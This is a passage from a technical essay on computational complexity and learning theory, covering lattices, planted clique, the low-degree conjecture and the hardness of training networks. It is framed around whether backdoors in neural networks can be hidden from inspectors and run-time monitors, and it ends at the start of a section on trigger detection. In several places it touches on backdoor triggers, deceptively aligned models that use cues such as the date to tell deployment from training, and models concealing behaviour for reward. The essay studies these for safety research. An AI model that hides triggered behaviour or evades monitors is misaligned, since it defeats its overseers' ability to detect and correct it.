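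In Pessiland, hard problems exist, but nobody can generate one together with its answer. One-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert on random inputs, therefore don't exist there, and cryptography is impossible without them. Hiding a backdoor behind a cryptographic problem also requires a hard problem (finding the trigger) whose solution the attacker already knows. In Pessiland, networks could be hard to analyse on average even though this method of hiding a backdoor would not work.

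Impagliazzo thought Cryptomania was closest to the real world, but he called the existence of public-key cryptography "fragile at best". In 1995 all the trusted public-key systems depended on factoring or discrete logarithms, and Peter Shor had just shown that a quantum computer could solve both.

### Turning any instance into random ones

For some problems, theorists can prove that hard instances are common if they exist at all. The standard example is the permanent of a matrix, which is like the determinant except that every term has a plus sign. The permanent of a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad + bc. Computing the permanent of large matrices is #P-hard. In 1991 Richard Lipton pointed out that it is just as hard for random matrices when the arithmetic is done modulo a suitable prime.

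There are 7⁴ = 2,401 possible 2 × 2 matrices of integers modulo 7, where only the remainder after division by 7 counts. Suppose a program computes the permanent correctly on 95% of them, and we want the permanent of the matrix A with rows (2, 3) and (4, 5), which may be among the other 5%. We pick a random matrix R, say with rows (1, 5) and (2, 3), and run the program on A + R, A + 2R and A + 3R instead of on A.

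| t | Rows of A + tR (mod 7) | Permanent (mod 7) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) and (6, 1) | 3 + 6 = 9, remainder 2 |
| 2 | (4, 6) and (1, 4) | 16 + 6 = 22, remainder 1 |
| 3 | (5, 4) and (3, 0) | 0 + 12 = 12, remainder 5 |

As t varies, the permanent of A + tR is a polynomial q(t) of degree 2, and three values determine such a polynomial. The value at t = 0, which is the permanent of A itself, is

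q(0) = 3q(1) − 3q(2) + q(3) = 6 − 3 + 5 = 8, remainder 1.

A direct calculation agrees: 2·5 + 3·4 = 22, which also leaves 1.

The method works because each of the three matrices, taken alone, is uniformly random. Multiplying R by 1, 2 or 3 modulo 7 and then adding A only rearranges the possible values of each entry. The program therefore fails on each matrix with probability 5%, and on at least one of the three with probability at most 15%. This bound holds for every A, including those on which the program is wrong. Repeating the procedure with fresh choices of R and taking the most common answer makes the probability of error as small as we like.

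For an n × n matrix the polynomial has degree n, so the method needs n + 1 points and a prime larger than n + 1. A program that is correct on all but a fraction 1/(3n + 3) of matrices would give a randomised algorithm that is correct on all of them. Theorists call a problem with this property random self-reducible.

The trick depends on the permanent being a low-degree polynomial in the matrix entries, and on getting another typical instance when a random matrix is added. For trained networks, nobody has expressed a question such as "does this model have a trigger?" as a low-degree polynomial in the weights, and adding large random numbers to the weights gives a network that training would not produce.

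### Lattices and learning with errors

Cryptographers want the same property for problems in NP, where whoever sets the problem can know the answer. In 1996 Miklós Ajtai found the first example, using lattices, which are grids formed by adding whole-number multiples of some basis vectors. Nobody knows how to find the shortest non-zero vector in a lattice efficiently when the basis vectors are long and skewed and there are hundreds of dimensions.

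In Ajtai's problem, the input is a large table of random integers modulo q, and the task is to find small integers, not all zero, such that multiplying each column by its integer and adding the results gives zero modulo q in every row. Ajtai proved that an algorithm that often solves this for random tables would also find fairly short vectors in every lattice. The reduction adds enough random noise to points of the given lattice to spread their positions almost evenly over one cell of the lattice. Those positions form a random table. Combining the columns with the solver's small integers cancels the table entries and leaves a lattice vector shorter than the ones the reduction started with, and repeating the process shortens it further.

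Oded Regev's learning with errors (2005) is the version that later cryptography uses most. Someone picks a secret list of numbers s and publishes many random lists a, each with the value of a·s (multiply matching entries and add) plus a small random error, modulo q. Let q = 23 and s = (3, 5). The list (4, 7) gives 12 + 35 = 47, which is 1 modulo 23, and (10, 2) gives 30 + 10 = 40, which is 17. Without errors, ordinary elimination recovers (3, 5) from these two equations. If errors of +1 and −1 change the published values to 2 and 16, elimination gives (1, 3), which fits both equations but is wrong in both positions. More equations would expose the mistake, but with hundreds of unknowns, elimination has to add so many equations together that the accumulated errors hide the answer.

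A random secret in this problem is as hard to find as any other, because anyone can choose a random list t and add a·t to each published value, which shifts the secret from s to s + t without changing the errors. Regev proved that an efficient algorithm for random instances would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating short vectors in every lattice. Later work removed the quantum step for some choices of q. Regev also showed that distinguishing the published values from random numbers is as hard as finding s, which makes the problem useful for encrypting messages.

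Cryptography based on discrete logarithms requires users to trust the choice of prime. Lattice-based cryptography avoids this doubt because an attack on random lattice instances would give an attack on all lattices. The guarantee is weaker for the key sizes used in practice because the reductions lose a lot of efficiency, so designers choose key sizes based on the best known attacks.

These reductions also do not connect cryptography to P ≠ NP. Bogdanov and Trevisan note that the lattice problems behind known cryptosystems are unlikely to be NP-hard, because they lie in both NP and coNP.

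### Why NP-complete problems resist this

Nobody has found a reduction like the permanent's for an NP-complete problem, and there is evidence that the usual kind, called non-adaptive, cannot exist. A reduction is non-adaptive if all its queries are fixed before any are answered, as the permanent's three matrices are. Bogdanov and Trevisan proved that no non-adaptive reduction can turn a good average-case algorithm for an NP problem into a worst-case algorithm for an NP-complete one unless NP/poly = coNP/poly, which most theorists think is false.

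An earlier argument by Joan Feigenbaum and Lance Fortnow explains the obstacle for reductions whose questions each follow the target distribution. If 3-SAT had such a reduction, a prover could use it to convince a sceptical checker that a formula has no solution, which nobody knows how to do briefly in general. The checker runs the reduction and sends its questions to the prover, demanding evidence for every "yes". The prover cannot fake a "yes", so it can lie only by answering "no" when the answer is "yes". Because the questions come from a known distribution, a fixed hint for each input length can give the checker the share of answers that should be "yes". Many false answers would make the share visibly too low, and the reduction still works if there are only a few. Unsatisfiable formulas would therefore have short proofs, given the hints, which is the conclusion that theorists reject.

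The result does not rule out reductions that choose later questions based on earlier answers, or reductions that examine the solver's code instead of only using its answers. In 2018 Shuichi Hirahara found a reduction that the result does not rule out, for a problem about finding short programs that print a given string, but nobody has shown that the version of the problem he used is NP-hard.

There is therefore no known way to derive hardness on typical neural networks from the NP-hardness of verification. Evidence that typical networks are hard to verify has to come from another source.

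### Planted problems

One source of average-case hardness is the planted problem, in which an observer receives a single object and must decide whether it came from a null distribution of pure noise or a planted distribution that hides some structure in similar noise. Detecting a tampered network among honest ones has the same form, with the distribution of honest networks as the null.

*Computational Complexity of Statistical Inference* (Bresler, Hopkins and colleagues), a report on a 2024 workshop, describes dozens of such problems with a statistical-computational gap. In these problems, the data contain enough information to reveal the signal, but every known efficient algorithm needs a stronger signal or more data, sometimes by orders of magnitude.

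Planted clique is the most studied example. It starts with a random graph, for example one with 10,000 vertices in which each pair is joined with probability one half. A clique is a set of vertices that are all joined to each other. In a very large random graph of this kind with n vertices, the largest clique has about 2 log₂ n vertices. For 10,000 vertices that formula gives about 27, which is too high. The expected number of cliques is about a dozen for size 21 and about 0.003 for size 22, so the largest clique nearly always has 21 vertices. The planted distribution takes the same random graph, chooses k vertices at random and joins them all to each other.

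| Size of planted clique | Can anyone detect it? |
|---|---|
| Up to about 21 | Random graphs usually contain cliques this large anyway |
| 22 to about 100 | Yes, by exhaustive search, but no known polynomial-time method works throughout this range as graphs grow |
| About 100 (√n) and above | Yes, from the largest eigenvalues of the graph's table of connections |
| Several hundred and above | Yes, by picking out the vertices with the most neighbours |

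Checking every set of 22 vertices would mean examining about 10⁶⁷ sets. Crossing the gap takes far less work than that, because a searcher can guess a few members of the clique and keep only the vertices joined to all of them. Each correct guess removes about half of the other vertices but keeps the whole clique. For a planted clique of 50, about 8.5 million random triples are enough to find one that lies inside the clique. The common neighbours of that triple are the remaining 47 members and about 1,250 other vertices, and 47 is comfortably above √1,250 ≈ 35. For a clique of 30, guessing five members takes about six trillion attempts, which is a lot of computation but possible.

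Planted clique with 10,000 vertices is not secure in the way that a cipher is. The hardness claim is about how the running time grows with the number of vertices, n. If the clique has, say, n^0.4 vertices, the number of members to guess grows with log n, so the running time eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. The same caution applies when using hardness theorems about networks to judge a network of a fixed size.

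### Evidence of hardness without proof

Proving that planted clique is hard would also prove that P ≠ NP, so researchers rely on indirect evidence. They have reduced planted clique to a range of statistical tasks, which means an efficient algorithm for any of them would also solve planted clique. Such reductions are difficult to design because they must turn one distribution into another as well as one problem into another. Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* that nobody knows of such a reduction even between random 4-SAT and random 3-SAT when both have many clauses.

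Another approach is to prove that a restricted class of algorithms fails. A statistical query algorithm has no access to individual data points. It chooses functions and receives their averages over the data, accurate only to within a set tolerance. Gradient descent on large batches is close to this, because each step follows an average over examples. Michael Kearns, who introduced the model in the 1990s, proved that statistical query algorithms cannot learn parity efficiently. But other algorithms can learn parity quickly from noiseless examples by solving linear equations, so a problem that is hard in this model may be easy for other algorithms.

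A third approach tests whether low-degree polynomials can tell the planted distribution P from the null distribution Q. For a graph, a polynomial of degree 1 can count edges and one of degree 3 can count triangles. The low-degree advantage is the best signal-to-noise ratio that any polynomial f of degree at most D achieves:

Adv(D) = max over f of (average of f under P − average of f under Q) / (standard deviation of f under Q)

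Counting edges is a simple example. A random graph on 10,000 vertices has about 25 million edges, with a standard deviation of about 3,535. Planting a clique of 50 vertices adds about 612 edges on average, or 0.17 standard deviations, which is too few to detect reliably. A clique of 100 adds 0.70 standard deviations, and a clique of 200 adds 2.8. For a clique of size k in a graph on n vertices, this ratio grows as k²/n, so even this crude test begins to work when k is near √n. For cliques well below √n, the advantage of polynomials of somewhat higher degree also stays bounded.

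In his 2018 thesis, Samuel Hopkins conjectured that such failures reflect a general rule. Suppose the null distribution is uniform, the planted distribution does not depend on how the vertices are labelled, and the advantage stays bounded up to degree (log n)^(1+c) for some c > 0. Then no polynomial-time test should succeed once a small constant fraction of the entries is replaced with random ones. The noise excludes methods such as Gaussian elimination, which can solve huge systems of equations that low-degree polynomials cannot distinguish from random ones, but which fails after slight corruption. The symmetry excludes tests that exploit a few special rows. A stronger version, which several later papers relied on, was that any test needs time of roughly n^D if the advantage stays bounded up to degree D.

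Buhai and colleagues refuted the stronger version in 2025. They hid the values of a secret polynomial in a graph and shuffled the vertices. Their planted graphs have zero advantage up to a degree nearly proportional to n, so under the conjecture, a test should need close to exponential time. But an algorithm can distinguish the graphs in time n^O(log n), even with noise. It guesses which of the shuffled rows carry the code, about log n of them, and then applies a standard error-correcting decoder.

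*The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026), a preprint from July, refuted the polynomial-time version as well. Mao assigns a hidden list of bits to each vertex and decides each edge by applying one random algebraic rule to its endpoints' lists. Mao chooses the lists so that no small group of them is linearly dependent, which makes any small set of edges behave exactly like independent coin flips. Each term of a low-degree polynomial depends on only a small set of edges, so the polynomial's advantage is zero.

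The whole graph still has far less freedom than a random one, and a simple test detects this. The test picks a few anchor vertices, records which of them each of about √n other vertices connects to, multiplies these bits together in many combinations, and checks whether the resulting columns are linearly dependent. They almost never are in a random graph, but they are in the planted graph if the noise rate is small, because enough columns are then unaffected by noise to preserve the dependence. The test takes time proportional to the size of the graph. However, Mao's program for generating the graphs needs some extra stored information, and he leaves open whether an efficient program can do without it.

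Neither counterexample gives a faster algorithm for planted clique, which has no comparable algebraic structure. Buhai and colleagues still treat a vanishing advantage as evidence of hardness, and Mao suggests that a repaired conjecture would have to exclude problems whose algebraic structure survives noise.

Both results matter more when an adversary chooses the structure. Someone could hide a backdoor using an algebraic construction like these, and a low-degree calculation would make the backdoor seem hard to detect even though a fast test could find it. A reduction from learning with errors is much better evidence that a backdoor is hard to detect. Low-degree evidence is also less reliable when the null distribution is not uniform. In a second construction by Buhai and colleagues, the null consists of random matrices with slightly dependent entries, and the largest eigenvalue separates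 the two distributions although low-degree polynomials cannot. Trained weight matrices also have dependent entries.

### Smoothed analysis

An instance can also be hard only because of an exact coincidence in its numbers. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced smoothed analysis in 2001 to study this possibility. An adversary picks the worst instance it can find, nature adds a little random noise, and the algorithm's score is its expected running time on the noisy instance. If σ is the size of the noise, the smoothed running time is

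max over instances x of (expected running time on x + σ · random noise)

This is the worst case when σ = 0, and it approaches an ordinary average case when σ is very large, because the original instance then hardly matters.

Their main example was the simplex method for linear programming, which Reluplex extends to neural networks. The simplex method is fast in practice, but in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty built linear programs on which it takes exponentially many steps. Spielman and Teng proved that, after small random changes to the numbers in any linear program, a version of the simplex method takes expected time polynomial in the size of the program and in 1/σ.

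Noise does not remove the hard cases of network verification. The proof that builds networks from 3-SAT formulas asks for outputs that exactly equal a target, but it can be made to tolerate noise by accepting any input within 0.1 of 0 or 1 and any output within 0.1 of the number of clauses, m. If the formula has no solution, at least one clause then scores 0.3 or less, so the output is at most m − 0.7, and small enough noise in the weights cannot raise it to m − 0.1. Since smoothed analysis lets σ shrink as the network grows, a verifier that was fast on all the noisy networks would also solve 3-SAT quickly. Some networks also remain hard to learn after noise is added to their weights.

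Noise makes a problem easier when its difficulty depends on an exact numerical coincidence, but does little when the difficulty comes from a combinatorial choice built with enough margin to withstand the noise.

### A distribution over networks

Applying these results to trained networks requires a distribution over networks. Bogdanov and Trevisan explain that a reduction between distributional problems may generate an instance more often than the target distribution does, but only by a polynomial factor. Otherwise a solver could do well on the target distribution and still fail on the instances that the reduction generates often. The reduction that produces the 3-SAT networks almost certainly violates this condition if the target is the distribution of networks produced by training.

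The simplest candidate distribution over networks has independent, normally distributed weights. Theorists can calculate with this distribution, and they have used it to test estimators of a network's average behaviour. But a random network performs no useful task. Results about random networks apply to trained ones only if training preserves the relevant properties, and the verification results show that the choice of training method can make a network easier to check.

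An adversary who chooses a network's weights can sample them from whichever efficiently samplable distribution is hardest to inspect. The theory gives its strongest results in this case. However, a theorem about undetectable backdoors compares the distribution of backdoored networks with that of honest ones, so it must also specify how an honest supplier produces networks. If it assumes that the honest supplier draws random weights, it may not cover a supplier who trains them.

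For ordinary models, the relevant distribution is that of the weights after training. Anyone with enough computing power can sample from it by running the training code, so it is samplable, but nobody has a formula for the probability of a given set of weights. Each choice of architecture, data and training length gives a different distribution.

Even a good average-case algorithm for this last distribution might not be enough, because developers do not release a random sample of the models they train. Suppose that, out of 1,000 trained models, 989 have faults that testing reveals, 10 have no faults, and one has a fault that appears only on a rare trigger. An inspection method that was wrong only about that last model would be wrong on 0.1% of the trained models. After the developers discard the 989, the same method would be wrong on one of the remaining 11, or about 9%.

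## Which functions training can learn

Training works in practice even though theorems show it can be hard, and people usually treat this as a puzzle. Someone who doubts that cryptographic hardness results apply to ordinary networks can cite the same theorems as support, because a function that training cannot learn should not turn up in an ordinary network.

### Fitting a training set

The NP-hardness results for training that began with Judd now cover very small networks. *On the Hardness of Training Deep Neural Networks Discretely* (Doron-Arad, 2025) reviews them for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Finding the weights with the lowest loss is NP-hard even with a single hidden neuron, and also when each input consists of only two numbers. Deciding whether the loss can reach zero is NP-hard once there are two hidden neurons. If the weights can be any real numbers, theorists believe the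 problem is harder than any in NP.

Doron-Arad shows that, under standard assumptions and a conjecture about polynomials, training a deep network is not in NP when each weight must be −1, 0 or 1 and the network has one input and one output. The proof uses neurons that multiply and divide, so the numbers inside the network grow extremely fast. Doron-Arad points out that numbers in practical networks do not usually grow this fast.

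Much of the difficulty disappears when the hidden layer has more neurons than there are training examples. Suppose that three examples have inputs 1, 2 and 3 and outputs 0, 1 and 0. The network

f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − 2·ReLU(x − 2)

fits all of them, since f(1) = 0, f(2) = 1 and f(3) = 2 − 2 = 0. Each further example needs one more neuron, which bends the line at the previous point. If the inputs are long lists of numbers, the same method works after replacing each list with a random weighted sum of its entries.

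This explains why a very wide network can fit its training set, but a language model trains on far more tokens (short pieces of text) than it has neurons, and its developers never need the lowest possible loss. The method would fit three random outputs equally well, so a perfect fit doesn't show that the network has learned anything about new inputs.

### Why cryptographic functions are hard to learn

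In the usual definition of learning, a learner receives examples (x, f(x)), with each x drawn from some distribution, and must produce a predictor whose average error on new inputs from that distribution is small. Theorists call this probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. In most of the results below, the learner may return an efficient predictor of any form.

*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), a survey, describes how cryptography provides functions that no efficient algorithm can learn. A pseudorandom function family contains 2ⁿ functions, one for each key of n bits. Anyone with the key can compute the function quickly, but without it, no efficient algorithm can tell the outputs from random numbers. An efficient learner that predicted unseen outputs better than chance could tell them apart, because nobody can predict random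 numbers better than chance.

Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant used public-key encryption instead. Anyone can encrypt random messages with a public key, so a learner can be given as many pairs of ciphertext and message as it needs. A learner that could predict the message from a new ciphertext would break the cipher. For some ciphers, the decryption function is simple enough for a small threshold network to compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that in results of this type, the data that are hard to learn from are encrypted random messages, which look nothing like photographs or text.

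These theorems give sceptics a good argument that gradient descent should not produce hidden cryptographic structure while learning to classify images. Gradient descent is an efficient algorithm that learns from examples, so it cannot learn a pseudorandom function from random inputs and outputs in polynomial time, whatever the network's architecture. These failures are also common because, as *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) observes, cryptographic assumptions make learning hard on average over a distribution of functions.

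### Assumptions about inputs and weights

Real data usually aren't designed to hide patterns, as encrypted messages are, so theorists have asked whether learning becomes easy when the inputs are "natural", or when the target, the network that generates the outputs to be learned, has "natural" weights. The results suggest that neither condition is enough on its own.

*Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2018) first considers the weights of the target network. Its targets are sums of ReLU neurons, clipped to lie between 0 and 1, and it studies learners whose predictions stay the same when all the inputs undergo an invertible linear transformation. If such a learner could learn one target A on every input distribution, it could learn nearly every target in the class, including the hard ones. This is because we can transform the inputs so that another target B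 turns into A, and the learner behaves the same way on both. Plain gradient descent does not have this property, but it does if the developer first whitens the data, which means transforming the inputs so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance in every direction.

Shamir then allowed smooth input distributions, including the normal distribution, and took periodic targets such as

f(x) = cos(2π · 20 · w·x)

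where w is a hidden direction of length 1. Moving one unit along w takes this target through 20 cycles. If x has 100 normally distributed entries and a learner's guess at w is 3 degrees off, the correlation between the guessed function and the target is only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. A random direction in 100 dimensions is usually within about 12 degrees of perpendicular to w, so almost every guess looks equally bad. Gradient descent has nothing to follow until it is already very close to the answer. The loss may have no false minima at all, because the problem is that it is flat nearly everywhere.

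Daniely and Vardi (2020), in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights*, removed Shamir's restriction on learners. They drew the first-layer weights at random, for example from a normal distribution, and showed that no efficient algorithm learns most of the resulting networks on every input distribution. Their networks have one hidden layer with about (log n)² neurons for n inputs. So no property shared by most random networks makes them learnable on every input distribution. However, the proof uses an adversary who picks the input distribution after seeing the weights, and natural data isn't chosen this way.

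Learning can be easy when the inputs are normally distributed and the weights are well behaved. In 2021 Pranjal Awasthi and colleagues gave an efficient algorithm for networks with one hidden layer, provided that the weight matrix is not degenerate, which rules out neurons with parallel weights. Adding a little random noise to any weight matrix ensures this. *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (Daniely, Srebro and Vardi, 2023) showed that networks with two hidden layers and a ReLU on the output remain hard to learn under the same conditions, even after random noise is added to adversarially chosen weights, as in smoothed analysis. The proof assumes the existence of pseudorandom generators that turn a short random string into a longer one that looks random, with each output bit depending on only a fixed number of input bits.

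*On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Li, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) returns to networks with one hidden layer. It uses a continuous version of learning with errors. The learner receives a point x and the fractional part of γ w·x plus a small error, where w is again a hidden direction. The problem is hard when γ is at least 2√d for inputs with d entries. A network can imitate a periodic function with one ReLU for each bend. Nearly all the normally distributed inputs lie within roughly √(log d) of the centre along w. Over that range the function has about √d · √(log d) bends, so the theorem covers hidden layers slightly wider than √(d log d).

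The weight vectors of all the neurons in this imitation can point along the same direction w. This makes the weight matrix highly degenerate, so the theorem does not contradict the efficient algorithm of Awasthi and colleagues. The outputs also contain a small amount of normally distributed noise. Li and colleagues leave open whether a very fragile algorithm could learn the networks if the noise were exponentially small, but they doubt that such an algorithm would be useful.

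| Theorem | Inputs | Weights of the target | Noise in outputs | Learners that fail | Assumed to be hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shamir, on natural targets | worst case | any linearly independent | none | those unaffected by linear changes to the inputs | refuting random K-SAT formulas |
| Shamir, on natural inputs | smooth, such as normal | periodic in one hidden direction | none | gradient methods | nothing |
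| Daniely and Vardi | worst case | random | none | all efficient ones | refuting random K-SAT formulas |
| Daniely and colleagues | normal | worst case plus noise | none | all efficient ones | breaking local pseudorandom generators |
| Li and colleagues | normal | worst case | small | all efficient ones | approximating short lattice vectors |

In four of the five rows, an adversary controls either the inputs or the weights. In the other, Shamir's second theorem, the target is unusual. None of the theorems covers real-world data, where both the inputs and the target have structure that nobody knows how to write down. The theorems don't refute the sceptic's argument, but they also don't show which functions ordinary training does learn.

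### Parity on 30 bits

Gradient descent usually cannot learn parity, and a small case shows why. Each input is 30 random bits, labelled odd or even according to how many bits in a hidden subset are 1. There are 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, possible subsets.

Slightly more than 30 examples are usually enough to find the subset by solving linear equations, because each example rules out about half of the remaining candidates.

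Gradient descent has trouble with parities because a nearly correct subset of bits predicts no better than a completely wrong one. Suppose the true subset is bits 1, 2 and 3 and the network has found bits 1 and 2. Its answer is right exactly when bit 3 is 0, which is half the time. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated.

This makes each gradient almost useless. The part of a gradient that depends on the labels is an average over examples of the label (1 or −1) times a quantity the network computes. If that quantity is scaled so that its average square is 1, its squared correlations with all 2³⁰ parities add up to at most 1, because parities are uncorrelated with each other. The average squared correlation is therefore at most 1/2³⁰, and a typical correlation is at most about 1/2¹⁵, or 0.00003. Estimating the average from a batch of 1,000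 examples gives an error of about 0.03, a thousand times larger. Measuring a correlation that small would take around a billion examples per step.

If the learner knows that the subset has only three bits, or training somehow exploits this, there are 4,060 candidates. The typical correlation could then be as large as 0.016, which a few thousand examples are enough to detect.

The averaging argument shows that any given algorithm fails on some parities, but an algorithm could still succeed on a particular one, such as the parity of all the bits. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, proved that training fails even on a fixed parity for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, standard random starting weights and a little noise in each step. For nearly all weights, the gradients are exponentially small in the number of bits that determine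 the parity, so training resembles a random walk. A network needs only one more neuron than that number of bits to represent the parity. For a network with 100 neurons that trains for a million steps, the theorem applies to the parity of 2,000 bits. In practice training fails on much smaller parities, so the theorem explains why training fails but not the size at which it starts to fail.

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks to compute the parity of k = 2, 3 or 4 relevant bits hidden among n = 10, 20 or 30. They tested 15 types of network with several batch sizes, loss functions and starting distributions. For every combination, at least one learning rate led to perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of 25 runs. Small transformers also succeeded, though less reliably. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of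 n that increased with k, as the theory of statistical queries predicts. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) shows that a variant of gradient descent that uses only the sign of each gradient entry can match the theoretical limit.

In most of these runs the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell suddenly. Random guessing would produce some lucky early successes, but Barak and colleagues saw none in a million runs. Instead, the weights on the relevant bits grew slightly faster than the others from the start, before this had any effect on the error. The scaling also became worse as n grew. With four relevant bits among 1,000, there are about 41 billion subsets, which a very large training run might manage. With ten, there are about 3 × 10²³.

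Furman and colleagues studied why training fails to learn parity in tree tensor networks, which combine their inputs through a tree of multiplications, even though these networks can represent it. Every local minimum with the smallest possible weights is a global minimum, so training does not get stuck in bad minima. The obstacle is a saddle point, where the slope of the loss is zero but the loss falls in some directions. For parity on n bits, they proved that the saddle around a half-learned solution has order at least n/2. With 30 bits the order is at least 15, so moving a distance of 0.1 from the saddle would lower the loss by something like 0.1¹⁵, or 10⁻¹⁵.

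### What ordinary training favours

Some evidence suggests that networks favour simple functions even before training. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) describes an experiment on networks with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs and one yes-or-no output. Such a network gives an answer for each of 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ functions it might compute. When the weights were random, the functions that came up most often were all simple, in the sense that a standard compression method could shorten their tables of 128 answers. Trained networks also made more errors on new inputs when the target function was more complex.

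*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reviews similar evidence, including direct calculations for simplified networks, and concludes that networks on yes-or-no data have an intrinsic bias towards simplicity. This supports the sceptic, because a pseudorandom function's table of answers looks random to any efficient compressor, even though its program and key give it a short description.

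A bias towards simplicity offers less protection against triggers. If a network answers correctly on 127 of the 128 inputs and misbehaves on one, seven bits are enough to name the exception, so its function is almost as simple as the correct one. The experiment also used tiny networks, and a bias in their random starting weights may not hold for large networks after long training.

*On the non-universality of deep learning* (Abbe and Boix-Adserà, 2022) derives limits on training from symmetry. In a fully connected network, random starting weights favor no input coordinate over another on average, so training works the same way on a dataset and on a copy whose coordinates are shuffled identically in every example. If the starting weights are equally likely to be positive or negative, the same is true when the signs of certain coordinates are flipped in every example. A training method that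 learns one function must therefore also learn all its shuffled and flipped versions, which may be too varied for gradients to distinguish.

They proved that, for inputs of 1 or −1, noisy gradient descent on such networks can do better than a constant guess exactly when the target has a noticeable correlation with the parity of a few inputs, or of nearly all of them. Networks with one hidden layer already reach this limit, so adding depth does not help with this task. They also showed that stochastic gradient descent cannot learn the sum of the inputs modulo 8 from noisy labels if a well-studied cryptographic assumption about noisy parities holds. If it could, it would also learn the sum after an unknown set of sign flips, which would contradict the assumption.

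Their results also show that training can learn complicated functions in stages. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ is relatively easy to learn because training can find x₁ first, then use it to find x₂, and then x₃. The product x₁x₂x₃ alone has no such first step, and the number of training steps must grow at least as fast as the cube of the number of inputs. Real tasks may be learnable because they contain many such intermediate steps.

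Abbe and Boix-Adserà acknowledge that their limits on what gradient descent can learn require noise in the gradients, and that real data usually lack the symmetries they assume. For example, shuffling the pixels of a photograph does not give another plausible photograph.

### Hard to learn and hard to inspect

Even if training produces only learnable functions, the resulting networks may still be hard to inspect. The networks built from 3-SAT formulas compute functions that are learnable but hard to inspect. Each clause depends on three variables, so the output y, which counts the true clauses, is a polynomial of degree at most 3. With 100 variables, such a polynomial has 166,751 coefficients. Each random input of 0s and 1s gives one linear equation in these coefficients, and on average fewer than 1.4 million examples determine them all. A learner could therefore recover y exactly in polynomial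 time, but deciding whether y ever equals the number of clauses is still NP-hard.

Conversely, a function can be hard to learn even when the network that computes it is easy to interpret. The standard network for parity has non-zero weights on exactly the bits in the hidden subset. Gradient descent has great difficulty finding this network, but anyone who could read its weights would immediately see which bits are in the subset.

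The definition of learning also allows errors on rare inputs. Suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains a trigger, which is a secret password of 30 random bits. The trigger appears in about one in a billion random inputs, so a learner that ignores it has an error of about 10⁻⁹. Models with such triggers therefore count as easy to learn, because the learner doesn't have to reproduce the dangerous behaviour. ARC has proved that an efficient learner for a class of functions does yield an efficient defence against triggers in one formal setting, which restricts how the attacker chooses the trigger.

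This example also partly supports the sceptic. Training on clean data does not push gradient descent towards creating a password, since the password has almost no effect on the loss. But for the same reason, a low loss is almost no evidence of how the model behaves on inputs that training rarely or never included. A deceptively aligned model might use ordinary, easily learned clues such as the date to recognise that it is no longer in training.

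### Other starting points and training signals

The limits on gradient descent depend on the network's architecture and starting weights. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved in 2020 that stochastic gradient descent on a carefully designed network can emulate any efficient learning algorithm. Abbe and Boix-Adserà explain that the design includes modules for memory and computation and relies on specially chosen starting weights. Such a network can learn any parity by carrying out Gaussian elimination while appearing to train normally.

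Nobody trains networks like this in practice, but the result rules out any general theorem that gradient descent cannot learn parity. It also raises the question of what fine-tuning can learn. Developers who fine-tune a model continue training from useful weights that are far from random, so the symmetry arguments no longer apply. The cryptographic results still apply to emulation because they cover every efficient learner that receives random examples.

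Some functions that are hard to learn from inputs and outputs alone can be learned from richer training data. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) studies models that produce an answer step by step, where each step depends on a threshold applied to a weighted sum. Under cryptographic assumptions, these models are hard to learn from questions and final answers alone. Examples that include the intermediate steps can reveal enough about the target model to make learning easy, at least when all the steps come from the same source.

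Parity is easier to learn when the training examples include intermediate steps. Suppose each example lists the running parity after each of the 30 bits. To find out whether bit 12 belongs to the subset, a learner only has to check whether the running parity ever changes at position 12. It answers 30 separate yes-or-no questions instead of choosing among a billion subsets. Language models train on worked solutions, program code and textbooks, all of which contain intermediate steps. A model could even learn a cipher from a written description, without inferring anything from encrypted messages.

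Reinforcement learning also differs because the model's outputs influence which examples it receives. A learner that can choose its inputs can easily learn parity. Setting one bit to 1 and the rest to 0 shows whether that bit matters, so 30 such queries are enough to find the whole subset. But Daniely and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Sitan Chen and co-authors that, under cryptographic assumptions including learning with errors, some ReLU networks of fixed depth remain hard to learn even when the learner can choose every input.

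A reinforcement learner also has no fixed target to imitate. The cryptographic theorems concern a learner that has to recover a secret somebody else chose. They do not rule out a model learning to conceal some behaviour with any secret of its own choosing, if doing so raised the reward.

The sceptic has a better argument about whether training can reach such a structure by small steps. A half-built cipher conceals nothing, so training might not reward partial progress. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) says that minor changes to cryptographic constructions can destroy their security, and that models suited to training on noisy data do not easily express cryptographic operations.

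The same paper nevertheless argues that ordinary networks already have cryptographic hardness from their random starting weights. A layer of random weights can compress a long list of numbers into a shorter one while roughly preserving the distances between lists. Some problems about such a layer are hard for the same reason that learning with errors is hard. Training would only have to preserve this hardness. The argument applies most directly to a network whose first layer stays random while training adjusts the later ones, but developers normally train every layer.

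## Detecting a trigger at run time, and obfuscated programs

An inspector who examines a model before anyone uses it must decide whether it contains a backdoor without being given a particular input to check. Cryptography can make that task infeasible, even for an inspector who can read every weight. A monitor that runs alongside the model has the narrower task of deciding whether each input is a trigger as it arrives. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) modeled the monitor's task as a game and studied which side wins.

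### The game

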